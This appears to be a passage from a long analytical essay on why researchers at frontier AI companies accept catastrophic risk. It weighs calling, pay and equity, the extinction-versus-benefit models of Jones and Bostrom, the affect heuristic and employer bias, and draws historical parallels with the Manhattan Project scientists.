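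If AI researchers resemble zookeepers, those with a calling will put up with more for the work. But the keepers gave up their own money, evenings and comfort. The study gives no reason to think that a calling makes people more willing to endanger others, and the keepers' sense of duty to the animals suggests the opposite.

The keepers' high standards matter just as much for AI. Thompson said that people with a calling feel "moral outrage" when they disagree with management, and can become a persistent problem for it. Allen's thesis, *The Struggle Itself Toward the Heights*, also found a moderate link between calling and moral duty, though in a small sample of 30 zookeepers. On this evidence, a company that hires people for their devotion to its mission is also hiring people who may later criticize it.

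*AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite scientists who are outspoken online and have repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies. A calling would explain this behavior, but so would bargaining power. These scientists are among the most sought-after in the world and could easily find another job, whereas a zookeeper has few other employers to choose from.

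Employees who see their work as a calling may complain a great deal but seldom leave. This makes a company more cautious only if its managers act on complaints from people they do not expect to lose.

### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer, has asked researchers at frontier AI companies why they do this work. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she said she had spoken for about an hour each with friends, acquaintances and strangers. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, almost all said they had no idea. She said that most people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years, and that it was not uncommon for researchers to see perhaps a 10% chance that AI kills everybody. Sun said she probably wouldn't build the technology if she believed such things.

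The more common answer was abundance. Researchers told Sun that AI would end disease, make people immortal and make goods so cheap that nobody would need to work for a living. She thinks this vision truly inspires them and makes them willing to accept the risks, which corresponds to a large b in the bookkeeping rule.

Many also believed that the path of technology is fixed and that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. That belief reduces d and leads to other reasons for joining. A researcher at Anthropic who is sure that OpenAI and Google will carry on may decide that she can at least make a safer product, and that she might as well make money, or "get my bag" in Sun's slang.

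Young people in Silicon Valley talk half-jokingly about a "permanent underclass", the people who will own no share of AI when their labour stops being worth anything. Sun thinks few of them believe in it literally. But many told her that fear of it had led them to look for jobs at AI companies, and a doctoral student at Berkeley said that about half of her cohort were finishing early to take such jobs.

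A forecast of mass unemployment makes equity in AI companies more attractive. The prospect of extinction doesn't add to the appeal, because the shares would then be worthless, but someone who puts extinction at 10% and mass unemployment at 60% still has a good reason to want them.

Sun has written that "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. In the interview she said this is mainly true among venture capitalists and start-up founders, who use the word for people they think would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. In this group the frontier story directly discredits caution, because they see a careful person as neither "a pioneer" nor "a serious builder".

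Sun said the stigma is weaker inside the AI companies, where many employees are "doomers" themselves and technical safety work carries status, partly because pioneers of the field such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. She thinks the label matters mostly because impressionable young people may avoid safety work if it looks embarrassing. By contrast, she suggested that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care a lot, because the best researchers would otherwise go elsewhere.

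One very influential person told her that he was more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. Another worried that humans would still be in charge. She thinks such views are uncommon, even inside the AI companies.

Sun's account cannot show how common any of these beliefs are, because she did not say how many interviews she did and drew partly on her own circle. She kept the conversations off the record, so nobody can check her summaries or count the answers. She also described no comparison group of people who turned such jobs down, which a claim about selection needs most. The researchers were explaining a choice they had already made, so they may have come up with some of their reasons later. However, anonymity probably makes people more willing to admit that they want money.

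### Pay and equity

Pay at the leading AI companies is high enough to explain much of their appeal without any heroic narrative. Fore reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. By November, each employee was costing the company more than $100,000 a month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). The top of that salary range is about $34,000 a month, so much of the cost was presumably stock.

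Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts about 1.77 billion shares under employees' options (rights to buy shares at a set price) and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units (shares promised to staff). At $83 each, these 2.8 billion shares were worth $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

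That average overstates what a typical employee will receive. It does not subtract tax or the price employees must pay to exercise their options, and the early hires hold far more than the rest. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that at least 400 of them have stakes worth $100 million or more. The shares have also fallen since the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Nolan reports that the valuation has been approaching $1 trillion, which would put the average at about $29 million.

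For someone with a stake of that size, r may outweigh everything else in the rule, making a belief in curing disease unnecessary. But the money explains why people stayed better than why they joined, at least for the earliest employees. They chose Anthropic when it was a small research company with no product, and could not have counted on such wealth. People who joined in 2026 had a much better idea of what they might gain.

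The behaviour of Anthropic's founders is ambiguous. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but their stakes are worth about $19.9 billion each at the offering price, so each would still keep about $4 billion. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that they have also filed to sell $1.96 billion of stock between them, but concedes that nobody can determine their motives from this. They would have to sell shares whether they wanted to give the money away or spend it.

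Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Another wrote online that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer.

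This question is a weak filter because applicants can easily guess the right answer and give it without sacrificing anything. Some also pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. The company may select people who are good at sounding devoted as well as people who are devoted.

### Telling money from mission

Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have become his to keep. The prospect of that money did not keep him there, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could better afford to leave than someone with no other stake. He is also only one person, and employees who stayed for their shares are unlikely to say so publicly.

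The timing of departures would provide a broader test of whether money keeps worried people in their jobs. If it does, resignations over safety should cluster just after employees' stock vests or they become free to sell it. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Mills notes that researchers at Google who resigned over safety had worked there for years and presumably already had their stock. This fits the pattern, but it rests on an assumption about a handful of people.

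Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day the shares began trading. Counting the employees who leave would not show what had motivated them to work there. A researcher who retires at 35 was probably there at least partly for the money, while one who takes a badly paid job at a safety charity probably was not. Staying is hard to interpret while most of a person's wealth is tied up in the company.

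Researchers' choices between projects would be better evidence of what motivates them. A larger r raises the danger a person will tolerate on any project, whereas belief in a mission raises it only for work that serves the mission. Someone who works for money should therefore accept equally dangerous work at the same pay even if it offers no cures and no place in history. Someone who works for the mission should turn that work down, but should be willing to take a pay cut to join a company that seems to serve the mission better.

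The fall in Anthropic's share price offers another way to test whether money or the mission sets employees' tolerance for risk. If money does, employees who have lost the most on paper should become quicker to object or leave than colleagues who do the same work but hold little stock, whereas if the mission does, the size of the loss should make no difference.

Even a careful test might not completely separate the desire for money from belief in the industry's story about the future. Sun's interviews suggest that some people want AI shares so badly because they believe what the industry says about the end of paid work.

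## How expected benefits change the danger people see and accept

The researchers who told Jasmine Sun that AI would end disease and make goods almost free also seemed ready to accept its dangers in exchange. The appeal of such large benefits could raise their risk tolerance by making the danger seem worth accepting, or lower their risk estimate by making the danger seem smaller.

In the bookkeeping rule, r + b > d × L, a larger expected benefit should raise only b. If it also lowers d, the researcher counts the same benefit twice. Suppose r is 1, L is 1,000, and a researcher's b has risen from 2 to 6 because she has come to expect more from AI. She now tolerates any risk below 0.7%, so she should still stop if she thinks her work adds 1% to the chance of catastrophe. But if her enthusiasm also lowers that estimate to 0.6%, she carries on, even though the technology is no safer.

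### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year for as long as people run it, but each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose only how long to run it, and if they survive, they keep the higher income forever. Jones admits that his risk figures are completely made up.

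Society should keep the AI running as long as

v < g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a person's yearly consumption at about $40,000, which makes v roughly 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 10. People should therefore run the AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

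How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The natural logarithm of consumption must then rise by 4, so people must become about 55 times richer. This takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years with a 1% annual risk of extinction is about 67%, so the best choice in this case is to accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

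Economists measure risk aversion with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when extra consumption loses its value faster. With γ at 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. With γ at 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. The one-in-three answer is also sensitive to the yearly danger. If that is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ falls to 5, below 6, and even people with logarithmic utility should never switch the AI on.

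Jones then changes the setup so that all the danger comes when people first switch the AI on. He also considers cases where AI immediately brings infinite wealth, or cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespan |
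|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Once γ reaches 2, infinite wealth adds little to well-being, because well-being then has a ceiling. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, a year with limitless money is worth only 7. That gain would justify at most a one-in-seven, or 14%, chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

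Longer life has no such ceiling because, as Jones puts it, it comes "in the same units" as the danger. With future years discounted at 1% a year, a person with a 1% yearly chance of dying can expect the equivalent of 50 more years. Halving that chance to 0.5% doubles the person's lifespan and raises the figure to 67. Losing a quarter of 67 leaves 50, so the longer life alone justifies a 25% risk, and faster growth adds a few percentage points. Somebody who expects AI to cure most diseases, as Amodei does in his essay, can therefore consistently accept far more danger than somebody who expects it only to make people rich.

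### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his case for building superintelligence largely on the prospect of longer life. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Like a patient who declines the operation, people without superintelligence will still die eventually, and about 170,000 already die every day. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

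His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

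The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If AI gave people 60 more years of life, compared with 40 without it, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. Raising life expectancy also isn't enough to make a gamble acceptable. With a 96% chance that everyone dies at once, average remaining life is still 56 years, which is more than the 40 without AI.

Bostrom then asks how long people should wait before launching. Safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, but people die of other causes in the meantime. He finds that launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher, waiting is better, though typically for less than ten years. The best wait is shorter if safety research progresses very quickly, because the danger soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If the danger is extreme and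 safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. For many of the parameter values he tries, he recommends that developers move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

A researcher who relied on Bostrom's argument would need to know how fast safety research is reducing the danger, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring warnings about that progress. People who build AI have encountered it. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in the newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading describes Bostrom's view, not necessarily Clark's.

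### The people missing from the sums

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. When he posted the paper on a forum, he explained that he had planned a second analysis that would give weight to future generations, but set it aside to keep the text from growing even longer. That analysis might well have reached a different conclusion. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

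A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* made a similar complaint about Jones, writing that he leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". This is partly unfair, because Jones does count people who are not yet born, although he discounts their well-being. When he discounts it less, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2), and it would approach zero if he stopped discounting altogether. But if AI also doubles lifespans, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

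That last result depends on the assumption that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would halve it within two centuries anyway, AI would help only the generations before then, while the danger would threaten every later generation too. Jones himself points out that his calculation also leaves out the feeling, shared by many people, that extinction is worse than the same number of expected deaths. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each individual faces the same odds.

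Neither calculation accounts for whether people consent to the risk. A heart surgeon's patient has agreed to the operation, but the patient in Bostrom's analogy is all of humanity, including everyone who would refuse. An average can't stand in for consent because people differ in how much risk they would accept. In Jones's model, people with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 40 years, at a 33% risk, while people with γ at 2 would want it switched off after four and a half years. Whoever controls the AI decides for both groups. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

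Asking for people's consent doesn't always lead to more caution, though. Jones expects poor people to accept larger gambles than rich people, because they would gain more from higher consumption. A dying patient could complain that healthier people had refused a possible cure on her behalf. A vote or a treaty could settle such disagreements more legitimately than a company's calculation, but it would still impose the result on the losing side.

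Some opponents reject the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as making a case for speeding up AI, and he calls that case abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, he would lose fewer years than Bostrom's average person if AI killed him, so on life expectancy alone he should find the risk more acceptable than most people would, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

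### When the prize makes the danger look smaller

Jones and Bostrom both fix the chance of catastrophe first and then ask whether the benefits justify it. People judging a real technology may be unable to assess its risks and benefits separately. Actual risks and benefits tend to rise together, if they are related at all, because societies rarely tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless. But people usually judge a technology to be safer the more beneficial they think it is.

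In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity judged its benefits high and its risks low, while people who disliked it did the opposite. They attributed this pattern to people's general feeling about each activity. Psychologists now call judging something by whether it feels good or bad the affect heuristic. But the 1994 result has another possible explanation. When researchers ask how risky nuclear power is, some people may answer how risky it is after allowing for its benefits, in which case they have not misjudged the danger.

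*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) first tested whether careful thought explains why people who see more benefit in something tend to see less risk in it. The researchers asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to chemical plants. Half had about five seconds for each rating, and the rest had unlimited time. Time pressure strengthened the link between the two ratings, whereas it should have weakened the link if people were working out a net figure by careful thought. The average correlation for an item was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others, where −1 would mean that the people who saw most benefit always saw least risk. When the researchers compared each student's own ratings across the items, the two groups differed less, and the difference was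 only borderline statistically significant.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a grand promise. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each one, and rated it again. Each student read only that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described it as an almost unlimited source of energy that would help the economy grow, and left out accidents and waste.

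When a text discussed only risks or only benefits, average ratings of the other usually moved too. For example, after students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing new about benefits. Individual students' ratings were much less consistent. The texts shifted the rating they were meant to shift in only half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the direction the researchers had predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

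In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. People who read only about high benefits lowered their risk ratings by an average of 0.62 points on the ten-point scale. Reading about high risks lowered benefit ratings by 1.01 points, and reading about low risks raised them by 0.74.

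Risk ratings fell by 0.14, rather than rising, in the group that read about low benefits. This suggests that a little of the 0.62-point drop may come simply from rating the same thing twice. That leaves about half a point, which would matter in a close decision but could hardly make a terrifying technology seem safe. There is also no way to convert that difference in ratings into a change in the chance of extinction.

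Efendic and colleagues also warn that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. People might infer one rating from the other, or treat "risky" as another word for "bad". For a researcher at an AI company, the cause may matter less than the result. Good news about a technology's uses can make it seem less dangerous, even without any news about its safety.

These experiments tested students and online volunteers, not AI researchers. Specialists know much more about their subject than a volunteer knows about food preservatives, so a single paragraph is unlikely to change their judgment. But they may hear about the benefits every working day for years. An experimenter could give AI researchers the same information about a model's failures, also tell half of them about diseases the model might cure, and ask everyone for the probability of a specific accident.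 Asking for a probability instead of a ten-point rating would make researchers less likely to judge whether the risk is worth taking when they were asked how likely the accident is.

Some AI researchers' statements don't fit the affect heuristic well. Carlsmith and Hubinger both work for a company that promises enormous benefits, yet each puts the chance of extinction above 10%. Jones explains that the two beliefs might go together because AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the futures where it is powerful enough to transform living standards. A researcher who learns that AI is more capable than she thought should therefore usually raise her estimates of both the benefits and the danger. If she raises only her estimate of the benefits, the affect heuristic is a plausible explanation. But a high estimate of the danger doesn't rule out the heuristic's influence, since someone who says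 15% might have said 25% without the hope of a cure for cancer.

### Experts and their employers

Experts' estimates of danger also vary with where they work. In 1992, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic reported on a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public. Their shorter account, *Intuitive Toxicology* (published as Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, using Kraus's later surname), describes an "affiliation bias" in which toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than colleagues in universities and government did.

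The industry toxicologists trusted animal experiments in general about as much as the others did, or slightly more, but they were less willing to apply findings of cancer to people. Only 22% of them agreed that we can be reasonably sure a chemical that causes cancer in animals also causes it in people, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government toxicologists. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, found a smaller gap in Canada, where 42.1% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 58.3% of academics and 56.4% of government toxicologists. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 members each, so that gap alone could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reported a survey of 312 toxicologists in Britain, in which those in industry were again more favourable to chemicals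 than academics were.

Scientists' views of risk also vary with their discipline and employer. For *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental dangers. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than those at federal bodies or private laboratories.

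Industry toxicologists may discount alarming results for good technical reasons, not only because their employers would prefer the results to be wrong. The Canadian survey found that they had more experience than academics in testing products and working with human subjects. Experimenters often give animals far larger doses than any person would receive, and in the British survey 85.5% of all the toxicologists agreed that cancers that appear only at high doses lead to overestimates of the danger to people. A toxicologist who has seen several alarming results prove wrong would reasonably doubt the next one.

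Ambiguous evidence leaves room for both explanations. The Canadian researchers showed toxicologists a summary of four studies of one chemical in rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of them gave the same four answers as an official American panel. The toxicologists' judgements also varied with their sex and with how much they trusted people in authority. There is no equivalent of a rat study for human extinction, so AI researchers have even more freedom to reach the conclusion that suits them, whether reassuring or alarming.

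These surveys also cannot show whether a job changes scientists' views or scientists choose jobs that suit the views they already hold, because the respondents had already chosen their employers. A takeover would be a better test because it gives scientists a new employer they did not choose. If their estimates of danger fell afterwards while those of similar scientists elsewhere stayed the same, their choice of employer could not easily explain the drop, provided the study also followed anyone who quit.

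AI companies may not show the same pattern as the chemical industry. Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals safer than academics did. But in the interviews by Field and colleagues, the academics were the ones who doubted that AI progress would become explosive. AI companies may attract people who expect the technology to be extraordinarily powerful, and these people could easily see more danger than academics do and also accept more of it.

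## Why scientists keep going once the work is under way

A scientist who accepts a danger for some benefit has reason to reconsider if the benefit disappears. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By early 1945 Germany was losing the war and had no bomb, yet only Joseph Rotblat left the project, as the mathematician Y Cooper recounts in Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*.

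In the bookkeeping rule, r + b > d × L, the end of the German threat lowers b. Suppose r is 1, L is 1,000 and b falls from 50 to 5. The highest added risk the rule allows then drops from 5.1% to 0.6%. A physicist who thinks his work adds 2% to the chance of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear arms race that ends in war, should stop. He will carry on only if he finds a new benefit, enjoys the work enough to make up the difference, or never redoes the calculation. All of these seem to have happened at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Oppenheimer's staff designed the bomb.

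### Why the physicists joined and what changed

Oppenheimer described his colleagues' motives in a speech to them on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director. Los Alamos later published it as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He said many had feared that the enemy would build the bomb first, and some had joined out of curiosity or a sense of adventure. Others thought the world should learn what atomic weapons could do while people everywhere were sick of war, or that the United States was the country most likely to handle them well. He believed all these reasons were true and thought he had given each of them himself at some point. But he said the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity", because "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing".

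He also said that a scientist must be "willing to take the consequences" of spreading knowledge and power. But the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had borne the worst consequences three months earlier without having agreed to.

Oppenheimer said the fear of losing to Germany "wore off a little" once victory looked certain. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, the physicist Nina Byers (2002) finds it remarkable that so few people at Los Alamos then questioned whether to continue. She writes that it was common knowledge among them that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, so they no longer had a rival to beat. Byers also quotes a note by General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, about a conversation on 27 March 1945 with an official who asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no such rumours, and that flinching would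 make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised or even permitted the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead".

Groves's worry about reputations is a reason to finish almost any expensive project, whatever good it will do. The war with Japan was a better reason to continue. Allied forces planned to invade on 1 November 1945 and expected enormous losses. A physicist who thought the bomb would make the invasion unnecessary could still believe b was large after Germany surrendered on 8 May. The project's leaders had discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target as early as May 1943, so Germany's defeat changed less for them than for scientists who had joined to stop Hitler.

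### Robert Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war who led the research division at Los Alamos, was one of the few who raised the question. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, he told the historian Owen Gingerich in 1982 that he had asked Oppenheimer early on why the Russians were not involved, since leaving them out would cause terrible problems after the war. He said Oppenheimer always changed the subject.

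Sometime between January and April 1945, Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the laboratory's word for the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with Army intelligence and suggested he drop it. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About 20 people met to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

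Oppenheimer came and, in Wilson's words, "dominated the meeting". He pointed out that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and argued that they would organise the peace badly if they didn't know that atomic bombs were possible. The scientists also suspected that the Army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. By the end, they generally agreed that they should build and demonstrate the bomb, if only so that nations could make "a true peace".

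The scientists' worry about the bomb had become a reason to finish it. AI researchers who see themselves as guardians against catastrophe reason in much the same way. The scientists' argument may have been a good one, but part of it depended on demonstrating the bomb before the San Francisco conference ended. The conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, 20 days before the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July. That part of the argument no longer applied, yet the work continued. The fear of Army secrecy was still a reason to go on, but the government then used the bomb on two cities, which was not the kind of demonstration Wilson had wanted.

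Wilson himself called the group's conclusion a "rationalization". He was speaking 37 years later and admitted he had trouble remembering the dates, so he may have judged the group more harshly than he would have at the time.

### The months before the test

Los Alamos became busier as the German threat faded. In 1944 its physicists discovered that their plutonium fissioned spontaneously so often that a bomb that fired one piece of it into another would go off too early and fizzle. They would have to squeeze the plutonium with a precisely shaped explosion instead, a method called implosion that nobody had yet made to work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around the problem that August. Wilson, in *A Reluctant Division Leader*, recalls shouting "No! No! No! I won't do it!" when Oppenheimer offered him the new research division, though he eventually took the job.

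In March 1945, around the time of Wilson's meeting, Los Alamos set up a "Cowpuncher Committee" to "ride herd" on the final stages of implosion. William Parsons, a naval officer who led one of the divisions, had wanted such a committee to consist of "ruthless, brutal people" with the power to crush opposition, according to *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000). The physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

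If Feynman remembered correctly, he kept going because he did not reconsider his decision to join when the facts changed, not because he had become bolder or more optimistic. Rotblat described something more like a compulsion. In a remark Cooper quotes, he called the work "an addiction", in which people carry on just to finish the gadget without thinking about what will follow.

### "Technically sweet"

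Oppenheimer's best-known explanation for why scientists go ahead is about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee he chaired advised the American government against a crash programme to build one. By early 1951 physicists had found a far more promising design, and the objections faded. In 1954 a government board held hearings on whether to revoke his security clearance, partly because of his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. He told the board that scientists who come across something "technically sweet" simply "go ahead and do it". He said people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success, and that he could not imagine the committee's 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known what it learned by 1951.

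Oppenheimer said he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb, although there were some debates about what to do with it afterwards. This is close to the truth but too sweeping. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, refused to join the project, Joseph Rotblat left it, and Robert Wilson held a meeting about whether to continue.

Oppenheimer's testimony is consistent with two reasons for going ahead. The remark is often read as a confession that scientists can't resist an elegant problem. In the bookkeeping rule, such a problem raises r without any heroic story, because an engineer may find implosion absorbing even if nobody tells him that he is making history. But a design that works also shows that a rival could probably build the same weapon, which is a reason to go ahead whether or not the physics is beautiful.

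Oppenheimer may also have been justifying himself after the event. At his 1954 hearing, it helped him to sound like someone who would naturally have supported a promising hydrogen bomb, and his remark makes the decision look like part of a scientist's nature rather than a choice. Rotblat thought people usually make the thing first and then find "some justification for having produced it". Oppenheimer had told his colleagues that scientists cannot stop such work in November 1945, long before the hearing, which counts against this reading, but after Hiroshima he already had something to justify. Neither statement is good evidence of what he was thinking in early 1945, when he gave Wilson's group a political rather than a scientific reason to continue.

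Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about "technically sweet" problems when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He had stopped doing so by 2023, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star. His paraphrase left out what Oppenheimer had said about arguing afterwards, but Hinton did that too, since he began to warn the public about AI after the technology had succeeded. In the same interview, quoted by Fortune (2023), he consoled himself with the replaceability argument, which he called "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." A person can be moved by both this argument and the appeal of a sweet problem, and it is hard for others to tell which influenced them more.

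### Dissent in Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, another part of the Manhattan Project, had worked on the reactors and chemistry needed to make plutonium. By 1945 it had largely solved its main problems, and its scientists began to discuss the world after the war. The younger ones organised seminars, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

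In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. Many scientists at the laboratory believed that other countries could make atomic bombs too, because the ideas behind them could not stay secret. The committee argued that if the United States used the bomb first, in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose public support around the world, start an arms race and make an agreement to control such weapons less likely. It recommended revealing the bomb by demonstrating it in an uninhabited area.

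The report had little chance of success. It was dated 11 June, ten days after the committee advising the secretary of war had agreed that the bomb should be used against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded it with a note that Byers thinks he meant to weaken its effect. Four days later, a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, told the government they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". According to a passage quoted by Ptak (2008), they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

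Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed. Others signed a petition at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, another project site. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest recalls meetings there about the political implications of atomic energy. Szilard wanted many scientists on record as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds, whether or not they could prevent it.

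Compton also asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to poll the laboratory's scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way most effective at bringing a prompt surrender with few American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
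| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Ptak observes, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that people have used these figures to support opposite conclusions. The first three options all allowed eventual full military use, and 87% of voters chose one of them. But 83% chose an option that included some kind of demonstration. The most popular option is the most ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a naval base.

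The poll was not a random sample. Daniels had the section chiefs show the questions to "some of the members of their group", and he left out two parts of the laboratory. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. The date of the vote is uncertain. The published memo gives Thursday, 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. Ptak places the vote before the Trinity test, when nobody had yet seen the weapon work. The previous Thursday, 12 July, would fit both the weekday and Ptak's account.

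The voters had no option to say that the project should stop, and neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition asked for that. Byers mentions some discussion at Chicago of giving up even the test explosion, but most of the dissent was about using the bomb. This fits Oppenheimer's account of scientists surprisingly well, because the Chicago scientists had already had their technical success and were arguing about what to do with it.

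### Was Los Alamos simply too busy?

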